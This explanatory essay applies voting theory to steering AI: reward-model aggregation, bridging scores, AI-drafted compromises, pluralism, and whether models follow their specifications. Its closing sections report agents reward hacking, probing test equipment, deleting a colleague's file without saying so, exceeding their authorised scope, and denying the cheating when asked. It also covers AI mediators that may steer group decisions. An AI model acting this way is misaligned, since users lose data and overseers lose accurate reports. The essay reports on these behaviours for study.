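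Some developers first replace the annotators' split votes on each pair with the majority's choice, treating the minority's choices as noise. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the rule from Borda's to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many of their pairwise contests they win. A then comes first, so a step that an engineer could regard as cleaning the data changes which letter the landlord receives.

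Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can also manipulate the result. If two of A's three supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A would have 6 points, B 5 and C 4.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixed standards using a public collection of comparisons in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Given pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds. The researchers also trained a model to estimate a range of possible rewards for each answer, which reveals disagreement that a single number hides. When they judged each answer by the low end of its range, the rate fell to 13.4%, with a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

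### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that training can adjust each answer's reward separately. In practice, a reward model must also score answers that were not in its training data, so it calculates rewards from features that many answers share. As a result, the model can give one answer a higher reward than another even when everyone prefers the other.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features. Two features, detail and politeness, can illustrate the paper's construction. Answer A has 2 units of detail and 1 of politeness, B has 1 of each, and C has 0 of each. Suppose 60% of annotators like detail and politeness equally, so they rank A over B over C. The other 40% care only about brevity and rank the answers in the opposite order.

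The best fit to these comparisons makes the gap between A and B equal to the gap between B and C. Only a weighted sum with a positive weight on detail and none on politeness does this. Adding a near-copy of each answer barely changes the weights. If the copy of C has 0.01 units less detail and 0.02 units more politeness, the majority prefers the copy because it gains more in politeness than it loses in detail, and the minority prefers it because it is shorter. The reward model still gives the copy a lower reward than C, because it gives detail much more weight than politeness.

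Ge and colleagues proved that a broad class of training methods, including the standard one, can produce a reward model that ranks an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. They also proved that these methods can fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward model to follow the majority's ranking whenever that ranking has no cycles and a linear reward can express it. They designed a rule that avoids both failures by modifying Copeland's rule to respect unanimous preferences. The rule assumes that a linear reward can represent each annotator's ranking.

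A more flexible reward model is not enough by itself to solve this problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail when rewards are polynomials of any fixed degree or come from certain small neural networks. They treat each principle in a constitution as a voter, which makes unanimity more relevant because three principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness will often agree on which of two answers is better, while a thousand people rarely will.

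Better data can help. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the differences between compared answers are all the same size and spread evenly across every direction. In the example, this would require many more comparisons in which politeness varied independently of detail. Even with such data, majority consistency can fail.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead allowed a separate correction to each answer's reward and looked for the smallest corrections that would satisfy both conditions. These corrections exist only for answers in the training data, so a deployed model can't use them. On real data from a deliberation exercise, their method for training the part that can be deployed produced only 16% fewer violations than standard training.

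These proofs show that failures are possible, not that they are common. For each size of reward model, they construct a case in which the model fails. Developers also usually train the features along with the weights, which the linear theory leaves out. But a developer can easily test for the problem by finding pairs of answers on which all annotators agreed and checking whether the answer they preferred received the higher reward.

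### How far average welfare can fall short

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information, and the other 20% each gain 20 points. Including it would raise the average benefit by 3.2 points (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% of the comparisons would favour leaving it out. The comparisons would be the same if the low-income students gained only 1 point each, but then leaving it out would be right.

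Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much benefit users can lose because of such missing information. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average benefit any policy could achieve divided by the average benefit a training method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means users might get only half of it.

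They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that people follow their own Bradley-Terry formula with the gap in value multiplied by a number β. A high β means that people nearly always choose the answer they prefer, even when they only slightly prefer it. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

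however many people take part. Ordinary preference training does worse than this, but never worse than D², provided that developers let it move the model as far as it likes from its starting point.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for ordinary preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
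| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The lower limit comes from populations in which a few people care a great deal. Take β = 5, and suppose one answer is worth 1 to about 20% of users and nothing to the rest. Many other answers are each worth 0.1 to the majority and nothing to the minority. The minority almost always choose the special answer, while the majority choose it about 38% of the time because they barely care. Overall, every answer wins half of its comparisons. The special answer has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others, but no method can identify it from such data.

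Developers normally limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, so that it doesn't lose its other abilities. With this limit, the worst-case distortion of ordinary preference training can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, it has no upper bound. Nash learning instead trains the model so that its answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any permitted alternative, which may require it to vary its answers at random. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without the limit.

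All these figures describe worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and kept other ratings to measure the benefit. Under Nash learning, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28. A new method that accounted for each user's groups reduced it to 1.08. They also proved that the distortion for a group approaches 1 when nearly all its members share a favourite that the model is allowed to give. This would help with the college chatbot, which can mention grants to some students and not others, but not with deciding whether to release a dangerous model, because everyone would have to live with the same decision.

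### What the theorems leave open

Arrow showed that no rule meets all his conditions for every possible set of preferences. But in many actual cases, one option beats all the others by a clear majority, and most sensible rules choose it. If 90% of a chatbot's users want it to admit when it doesn't know something, that decision isn't arbitrary. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he took Arrow's theorem as evidence that the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

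Preferences are also often single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting produces no cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins.

Suppose five people want an AI agent to ask for approval before spending more than $10, $20, $50, $100 and $500 respectively. The median limit, $50, beats $100 by 3 votes to 2 because the people who want $10, $20 and $50 all prefer it. It beats $20 by the same margin. Nobody can gain by exaggerating, as with the median limit on the job filter's errors. This doesn't contradict Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, which covers rules that must accept every possible ranking.

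The medical chatbot's owners do not have single-peaked preferences. If they did, the three policies could be placed on a line so that no group ranked the middle one last, but each policy is some group's last choice. Morreau (2025) explains this in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* for any set of rankings with the same pattern. Discussion might change the owners' rankings if it convinced the doctors that general information was less dangerous than a full answer. The doctors' ranking would then fit the line from full answer to refusal, and general information would win.

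Many decisions about AI, however, involve several questions at once. People who could settle a spending limit by itself may find, when they vote on packages that combine spending limits, privacy and price, that every package loses to some other package. They can often avoid this by voting on each question separately, but that ignores how the questions affect one another.

Another way around Arrow's theorem is to ask how strongly people feel. Arrow's framework uses only rankings, because he thought it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. The economist Amartya Sen argued instead that good collective decisions need more information than rankings provide. Developers could collect some of it with little extra effort. Halpern and colleagues report that with only one comparison per person, developers can't tell a population that is indifferent between two answers from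 one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences.

It is still difficult to compare one person's feelings with another's. Suppose three people rate two policies for a chatbot's records from 0 to 10. Ana gives 10 to deleting conversations every day and 0 to keeping them. Ben and Carla each give 3 to deleting and 6 to keeping. If the developer adds up the ratings, deleting wins 16 to 12. But if Ana's 10 means what the others would call a 5, keeping wins 12 to 11. The developer can't tell from the ratings whether this is so, and Ana has a reason to exaggerate once she knows how the developer will use them. Stretching everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 10 would treat a mild annoyance and a ruined life as equally important.

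People can still roughly compare claims by their consequences. If Ana is a dissident whose stored conversations could put her in prison, while Ben and Carla would only have to repeat their dietary preferences to the chatbot, Ana's claim is stronger, and a panel could establish that without measuring anyone's feelings.

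## Ways to reach one direction, or to need fewer

Every voting rule has faults, but a group that wants to direct an AI can choose which faults to accept. It can look for a single direction that people with different views can support, or leave more to individuals or communities so that the group has less to agree on. The right choice depends mostly on whether the decision has to be the same for everyone and whether the group can try again if it goes badly.

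### Rewarding agreement across groups

Majority rule lets a large faction outvote a small one every time. Polis, the platform behind Collective Constitutional AI, instead ranks statements by a score called group-informed consensus. Its software sorts participants into opinion groups, estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees with a statement, and multiplies the estimates together. The estimate for each group is

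(members who agree + 1) / (members who voted + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 make the estimate one-half when nobody in a group has voted, and stop a few early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1.

Suppose a chatbot's 110 owners fall into a group of 100 and a group of 10. In the large group 95 people support "Improve the chatbot's English", and in the small one 2 do, so it scores 96/102 × 3/12, or about 0.24. "Add more languages" has 70 supporters in the large group and 8 in the small one, so it scores 71/102 × 9/12, or about 0.52. The second statement wins, although 19 fewer people support it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that one small group can keep a statement's score low by uniting against it. A statement supported by all 100 people in the large group and nobody in the small one would score only 0.08.

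Other rules also give small groups extra weight, and they can choose differently.

| Rule | Improve the English | Add more languages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all owners who agree | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Average support, weighting each group by the square root of its size | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Polis score | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Support in the least favourable group | 0.20 | 0.70 |

*Community by Design* (2025) describes a system for funding open-source software that relies on square-root weighting, and calls the Polis score "largely ad hoc". Remesh, another discussion platform, uses the last rule. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Structure of Bridging* that Remesh and Polis differ in what they count as a good bridge between groups. If 60 out of 100 people support a statement and the groups have 70 and 30 members, Remesh's score is highest when 60% of each group agrees. Polis's score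 is highest when 30 supporters come from each group, or everyone in the smaller group and fewer than half of the larger one.

These rules suit a decision that needs the cooperation of every faction, such as a constitution that will stay in force for years. However, they don't give each person's vote equal weight. One more supporter in the small group would raise the Polis score of "Add more languages" by 11%, compared with 1.4% for one more in the large group. The extra weight protects a minority that the majority would otherwise ignore, but it would equally protect ten people who made money from scams and opposed a rule against them.

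The result also depends on how the software groups the owners. If it split the same 110 owners into two groups of 55, with support for both statements spread evenly, "Improve the English" would score 0.75 and "Add more languages" 0.49, and the winner would change. Blair and colleagues found a real case in a survey of French voters during the 2007 presidential election. The centrist François Bayrou was approved of by 47% of them, from across the political spectrum, but Polis's method ranked him 11th of 12 candidates because of where it happened to divide the voters.

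Polis can report only two to five groups, and it updates them continuously as votes arrive. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, recalculated the groups in 112 past conversations from the final votes alone and got a different number of groups in 42 of them. He claims only that the same votes can support both counts, not that his are more correct. The organisers also influence the result, since they wrote a median of 23 statements before voting opened.

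Blair and colleagues propose using many groupings instead of one. To score a statement, their method takes each of the other statements in the conversation, divides people into those who approve of it and those who don't, and measures how well the statement being scored bridges that divide. The score is the average of these results. When the researchers hid most of the votes, the method's rankings stayed much more stable than Polis's, which matters because participants usually vote on only a small share of the statements. But if people submitted twenty similar statements about prices, the method would count the divide over prices twenty times.

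Critics also say that rewarding broad agreement favours bland statements that everyone can interpret as they like. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested part of this criticism. They had a language model play people with opposing interests and judge whether each statement would permit or prohibit particular cases. A statement counted as ambiguous if these simulated people disagreed. In four Polis conversations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, ambiguous statements did not attract more support across groups. The evidence is fairly weak because the simulated judgements matched those of real people only moderately well in the one field where the researchers compared them.

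A statement can also be clear but useless as an instruction. In a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, the top statement under Polis's rule was a prediction that customers would have to pay more. Many supporters and opponents of the policy could agree with that, but it was not a proposal for what the city should do. People directing an AI could avoid this problem by accepting only instructions to the developer or the model.

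### Letting an AI write the compromise

A scoring rule can only choose among statements that somebody has written, and the best compromise may not be one of them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that writes new ones, in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works as follows:

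1. About five people each write a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best.
4. The participants rank the drafts they receive and criticise the winner in writing.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the participants vote again.

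Unlike Borda count, the voting rule prevents near-copies of a draft from changing which position wins. This matters when a machine can produce a dozen versions of the same sentence in seconds.

In one experiment, a member of each group wrote a statement to compete with the machine's and earned a bonus whenever the others preferred it. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human writers had some training but were not professional mediators, so the result shows that the machine was competent but doesn't show that it was better than an expert. Statements revised after criticism beat the originals about two-thirds of the time.

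The process also changed people's minds. As members moved toward a common position, the larger side's lead over the smaller grew by about eight percentage points on average. In the first of three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such change. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions received 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

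These changes of mind could mean that the AI is steering the group. In a trial assembly of 200 people representative of the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues checked whether people had moved toward whichever side the machine's statements favoured, and found no significant link. This makes that simple kind of bias unlikely, but a statement that favours neither side can still influence people by omitting a good argument.

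*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide real money between charities. AI facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, but in some conditions they pushed the decision in a particular direction. Participants trusted the process more in those conditions, so their trust is poor evidence that nobody steered them.

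Other systems may represent people with minority opinions less well than the Habermas Machine did. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked 1,000 Americans whether their opinion differed from most people's. Every model tested wrote summaries that were less representative of those who said yes than of everyone else. Unlike the Habermas Machine, these models summarised opinions without holding a simulated election, which may explain the worse result for minority opinions.

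Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, concede that a machine seeking the approval of a very large group might produce "short, bland statements". They suggest dividing 1,000 people among 100 tables of ten and finding common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. People could inspect the statements at every stage. But a minority of 20% spread evenly across the tables would have two members at each, and if every table's statement left out their view, that view would not reach the later stages.

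AI drafting is most useful when a fairly small group needs an agreed text and can vote on the final wording itself. The group gives up some control over which compromises it considers, but it can regain part of that control by having models from several companies write drafts and by publishing the rejected drafts. The developer whose AI the group wants to direct should not supply the only mediator, because its model would be helping to write its own rules. Some people will stay away no matter who supplies the mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a discussion if an AI ran it.

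### Keeping several statements

Sometimes a group doesn't need a single statement yet. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a way to produce a short list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. If the list has five statements for 100 people, each should represent about 20 of them. A language model looks for a statement that about 20 people would strongly support. The process then sets those people aside and repeats the search among the rest until everyone has a statement. The model must be able to predict how much a given person would agree with a new statement, and to write a statement that a given set of people would like.

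If the model performed both tasks perfectly, the process would provably give every sufficiently large group with a shared view some representation on the list. Real models only approximate this. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up, describes a working version that used OpenAI's GPT-4o and produced good lists. Writing statements was much harder than predicting agreement, so the system considered many drafts for each place on the list.

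A majority of 60% would get three of the five statements and a minority of 20% would get one, which neither a majority vote nor a bridging score would guarantee. The method works well for setting an agenda, such as choosing five proposed policies for a citizens' assembly to examine. But a developer with five conflicting statements still has to do the hardest part, which is to train one model. The method also fails people with rare views, since three dissidents in a group of 100 have no claim to a statement, even if they are the only people a policy could put in prison.

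### Letting chance settle a cycle

Owners who decide a chatbot's rules section by section might agree on most of them but have majority preferences that form a cycle on one. This happened when patients, insurers and doctors had to choose between full answers about drug doses, general information and refusal. Whichever option is fixed as the rule, a majority prefers a specific alternative. A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing an option at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats the lottery on average.

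When the three groups are the same size, each policy has a probability of one-third. Suppose instead that patients are 40% of the owners, insurers 35% and doctors 25%, with the same rankings as before.

| Contest | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer against general information | 65% to 35% | 30 points |
| General information against refusal | 75% to 25% | 50 points |
| Refusal against full answer | 60% to 40% | 20 points |

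In a cycle of three, each policy's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Full answers therefore get 50%, general information 20% and refusal 30%. If someone proposed always giving full answers instead, the lottery would gain 20 points in the 30% of cases where it picks refusal and lose 30 points in the 20% where it picks general information. The gains and losses cancel out (0.3 × 20 = 0.2 × 30), as they do for the other two policies.

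When one option beats all the others, a maximal lottery chooses it every time, so it would choose the blunt letter to the landlord that most people preferred and Borda count rejected. Adding a near-copy of an option cannot take probability away from the other options, so a developer can't shift probability toward an answer it likes by generating more versions of it.

Rémi Munos and colleagues brought the idea to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They train a preference model to predict how often people would choose one answer over another, instead of giving each answer a single reward. Training then compares the language model's answers with those from versions of itself and makes the winning answers more likely. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither side could do better by changing its strategy. Without the usual limit on how far training may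 move the model, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery over answers. Because the preference model does not have to put every answer on one scale, it can represent a cycle of preferences, which an ordinary reward model cannot.

Random choice suits small decisions that recur often, such as which of three styles a chatbot uses to open a letter. Over a million letters, each style's share would be close to its probability, and a bad draw would do little harm. Random choice suits the drug-dose policy badly, because two patients with the same question could get different answers and one might be hurt. It suits release decisions even less, because the group can draw only once. Randomness also makes compliance harder to check. An operator who made the AI refuse more often than agreed could blame the draw, so an auditor would need to count refusals over many conversations.

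A maximal lottery doesn't protect a permanent minority either. If 51% of users want one policy and 49% want another, the 51% get their way every time. A group could instead pick one voter at random and adopt that person's favourite policy. Each faction's chance of winning would equal its share of the voters, and nobody would have a reason to lie about their first choice. But a single extreme voter among a thousand would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting the policy, which is far too high if that policy could cause a disaster.

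### Settling fewer things together

Many conflicts about AI arise because one model behaves the same way for everyone. The five people who disagreed about how much an agent could spend without approval would not need a median limit if each could set their own. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for one model to serve people with different values. The table applies them to the question of whether eating meat is wrong.

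| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What people must still decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out the range of reasonable answers | Which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from a viewpoint the user chooses, such as that of a Jain or a cattle farmer | Which viewpoints it may adopt |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as people in some population would | Which population to copy |

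Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. "Steerable" here refers only to an individual choosing the model's viewpoint, a narrower meaning than it has for group control. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but a poor way to advise someone, who could get a different opinion each time they asked. Sorensen and colleagues also found evidence that ordinary preference training makes a model's answers less like the spread of opinion in the population, so developers may have to pursue distributional pluralism deliberately.

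A common arrangement combines personal choice with shared limits. Users decide how their AI talks, what it remembers and whose religious teachings it follows, while the same rules against fraud or attacks on power grids apply to everyone. People then have less experience in common, and neighbours may get quite different accounts of the same election. The arrangement fails when one person's choice affects others, as it did for the farmers whose AIs drained a shared reservoir.

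People also have preferences about what others do in private, and the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that these preferences cause problems even when nobody is harmed. Suppose siblings Tom and Priya have one subscription to an AI companion. Priya dislikes such companions but would rather use it herself than watch Tom come to depend on it. Tom enjoys them but thinks Priya needs the company more.

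| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Nobody uses it | Priya uses it | Tom uses it |
| Tom | Priya uses it | Tom uses it | Nobody uses it |

Suppose Priya may decide whether she uses it or nobody does. She prefers that nobody does, so "nobody" beats "Priya". Tom has the same right and prefers to use it, so "Tom" beats "nobody". But both of them prefer "Priya" to "Tom", so every outcome loses to another. Sen proved that no rule can always choose an outcome if it must accept all possible rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over one private matter each. This is known as the liberal paradox.

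Most people would let Tom use the companion and ignore the unanimous preference, because that preference rests on each sibling's opinion of how the other should live. That is usually the right answer for personal AIs too. But if the companion persuaded Tom to stop taking his medicine, Priya's objection would be about harm and would deserve more weight. Somebody has to decide which objections are about harm and which are only disapproval, and that decision must apply to everyone.

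### Which decisions can people make separately?

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley makes the strongest case for leaving AI models to separate communities. He contrasts two kinds of democracy. Pluralist democracy gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they are governed without letting them impose one way of life on each other. Homogenising democracy looks for the values that good people supposedly share and makes everyone follow them. His example is a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim. If residents vote on everything anyone builds there, the Muslims may never get a mosque.

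Masley thinks people who demand that a model represent the majority make the same mistake. He expects a vote on today's models would make them much more conservative, and perhaps make their answers about evolution uncertain. He would rather communities with radically different ideologies each had their own powerful models. He quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, recalling how an outside ethics board at Google fell apart within about a week, after protests over a conservative member. If a company's staff and critics can't tolerate one such adviser, the company is unlikely to let the whole public choose its model's values.

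He is right that a majority should not decide what every chatbot says about God. His prediction that more public influence would mostly produce "more wrong or hateful models" is less convincing. In Collective Constitutional AI, the public's model relied less on stereotypes than the company's did. The organisers used a bridging score and screened the participants, so a simple national vote might have turned out differently. This suggests that the result depends on how the organisers ask as well as on what the average person believes.

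Having separate models also doesn't settle whether to build a system at all. Bachmann and colleagues want that decision to give special attention to the harm the system may do to outsiders. If one community votes against building a model that could design dangerous viruses and its neighbour builds one, the vote protects nobody. A town that never uses a chatbot may still share a power supply with the data centre that runs it. Masley largely accepts this, since he wants democratic control over dangerous weapons, concentrated power and the risk of AI overriding what people want.

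People still disagree about which decisions should be shared and which should be separate. A reasonable test for leaving a decision separate is whether people who choose differently can escape the effects of each other's choices. A chatbot's religious views pass this test if believers can easily switch to another model. They pass less clearly if a school requires every pupil to use the same one, and releasing a model that could help start a pandemic fails.

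### What people would want if they knew more

All the methods so far start from what people say they want, but those stated wishes may rest on a mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help him would give him box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should similarly work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these wishes agreed.

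This could resolve some disputes that no voting rule can, such as the cycle over drug doses, if a factual mistake caused it. It also avoids tying an AI's goals to one period's moral opinions, many of which later generations would probably regret.

But nobody can observe what people would want under these conditions. Their wishes might not converge, and the order in which they learned things could change what they ended up wanting. Whoever defines the conditions therefore directs the result. A designer who thinks that wiser people would give up meat could build that assumption into "knew more", and the AI would then tell a billion meat-eaters that it was following their true wishes. They could not prove otherwise, because the method treats their present objections as possible mistakes. The group would therefore be unable to check and reverse a decision.

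The moral parliament, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord developed in 2009, rests on less ambitious assumptions. They designed it for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, and the delegates bargain and vote. A group could instead give seats to the moral views its members hold. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which gives even a majority a reason to bargain.

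Suppose 60 delegates care mainly about total benefit and 40 about individual rights. Together, the 100 delegates must decide whether a medical chatbot should give full answers about drug doses, and whether it should delete patients' conversations rather than keep them for research.

| Outcome | Value to the 60 benefit delegates | Value to the 40 rights delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 10 | 0 |
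| No full answers | 0 | 1 |
| Keep conversations | 1 | 0 |
| Delete conversations | 0 | 10 |

If a lottery decided each issue, the benefit delegates could expect 6.6 (0.6 × 11) and the rights delegates 4.4 (0.4 × 11). If they agree to give full answers and delete the conversations, each side gets 10. In an ordinary majority vote, the 60 benefit delegates would win both issues for a total of 11, and the rights delegates would get nothing.

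A parliament like this works best when there are several issues to trade and the factions care about different ones. It can do little when both sides care most about the same question, such as whether to release a model. It also still has a version of Yudkowsky's problem, because somebody must choose which theories get seats, how many each gets, and who or what speaks for them. If an AI plays the delegates, its developer could favour one side by making that side's delegates better negotiators. Human delegates bargain more slowly, but the people they represent can reject a deal and replace them.

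## Making the system carry out the decision

After a group decides, other people have to carry out the decision. Suppose a citizens' panel adopts the $50 limit from the earlier example, which requires an AI agent to ask its user before spending more, and the developer promises to comply. The limit then passes through five stages, and at each one somebody could weaken it without the panel noticing.

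| Stage | What should happen | How someone could weaken the limit unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Staff write the limit into the specification | A writer adds "normally", or leaves out subscriptions |
| Training | The model practises asking for approval | Engineers reward finishing quickly more than asking |
| Testing | Testers give the model chances to overspend | They try one purchase of $60 but never two of $30 |
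| Release | A manager holds back a model that fails | The manager accepts the failure to meet a deadline |
| Later changes | Every update keeps the limit | Someone edits the agent's instructions, or retraining for another purpose weakens the habit |

Most of these failures can happen without bad faith. An engineer who rewards speed, for example, may only want a more useful agent. If the developer publishes its specification, the panel can read the wording, but not the training scores, the failed tests or the later edits. An easy safeguard is for the panel to approve the final text, along with a few dozen examples of what it permits and forbids. OpenAI skipped this step in its 2025 survey.

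### How closely models follow their specifications

Even a conscientious developer can't fully comply with a text whose rules conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took pairs of values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests that set one value against the other. In one request, someone due to address a board in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers gave about 300,000 requests to 12 leading models, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them.

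They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec. Three AI judges read the whole document and voted on each response.

| Requests | All five models complied | Judges flagged all five |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Those on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five models respond differently and none of the responses is acceptable, the rules they were given are probably at fault. For example, the Model Spec told models to assume that users had good intentions and also to avoid giving risky information. If a request had both a dangerous use and a legitimate research use, answering it broke the second rule and refusing it broke the first.

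The three judges often disagreed too. They agreed about 72% of the time, while judges who flagged responses at random at the same rates would agree about 52% of the time. Their agreement was therefore only 42% of the way from chance to perfect. One response outlined a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed it because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because it counted leaving out established theories as an inaccuracy. Whoever picks the judge therefore partly decides what the specification means. If the specification came from a citizens' panel, the developer could send disputed cases back to the panel and add its answers to the specification as examples.

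Zhang and colleagues deliberately wrote hard requests, so models break their specifications less often in ordinary use than in these tests. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the text from 2025. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) present a way to turn any published rulebook into a test by writing four prompts for each rule, from a direct request to an attempt to pressure the model into breaking it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, failed 70.7% of the strictest applicable rules in the Model Spec. On the strictest applicable rules in Anthropic's constitution, one Claude model failed none and another failed 9.1%.

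This is weak evidence about which company's current models comply better, because GPT-4o is old and the judge was a Claude model. With two other judges, Rhodes and Singer got the same ranking, but one model's overall score varied by as much as 22 points out of 100. After allowing for how demanding each document is, they also found no clear sign that models follow their own maker's rules better than other models do. A model may therefore comply with much of a specification because it is generally well behaved, and its makers could easily credit the text instead. An unusual rule, such as a $50 limit, is a better test of whether the public's decision had any effect.

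### Agents that cheat

An agent can also appear to do a task while evading its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of this and other hazards on 1 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent finished the task without reporting the deletion.

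The rates in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* are averages over 25 such scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The range suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating if they work at it. But if an agent's ordinary tasks are as tempting as Gray Swan's, an agent that cheats on 0.8% of tasks has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). At that rate, a company that runs thousands of agents should expect some to cheat every day.

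Telling a model not to cheat only partly works. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models cheated 33.0% of the time, for example by looking up published solutions. A detailed list of forbidden behaviour, with automatic failure as the penalty, cut this to 8.5%. But the warning made four models cheat more, and much of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test equipment. A panel that gets a rule added to an agent's instructions should therefore ask for test results from before and after the change.

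Asking the model whether it complied is not a reliable check either. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated in the institute's hacking tests and most would not admit it when asked. Such behaviour also occurs outside tests set up to tempt the model. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something.

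### The release OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. It did worse than its predecessor on two tests. According to *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026), one measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other measured how it reported its own actions. A model that exceeds its authorised scope may ignore a group's decision, and one that misreports its actions makes this harder to discover.

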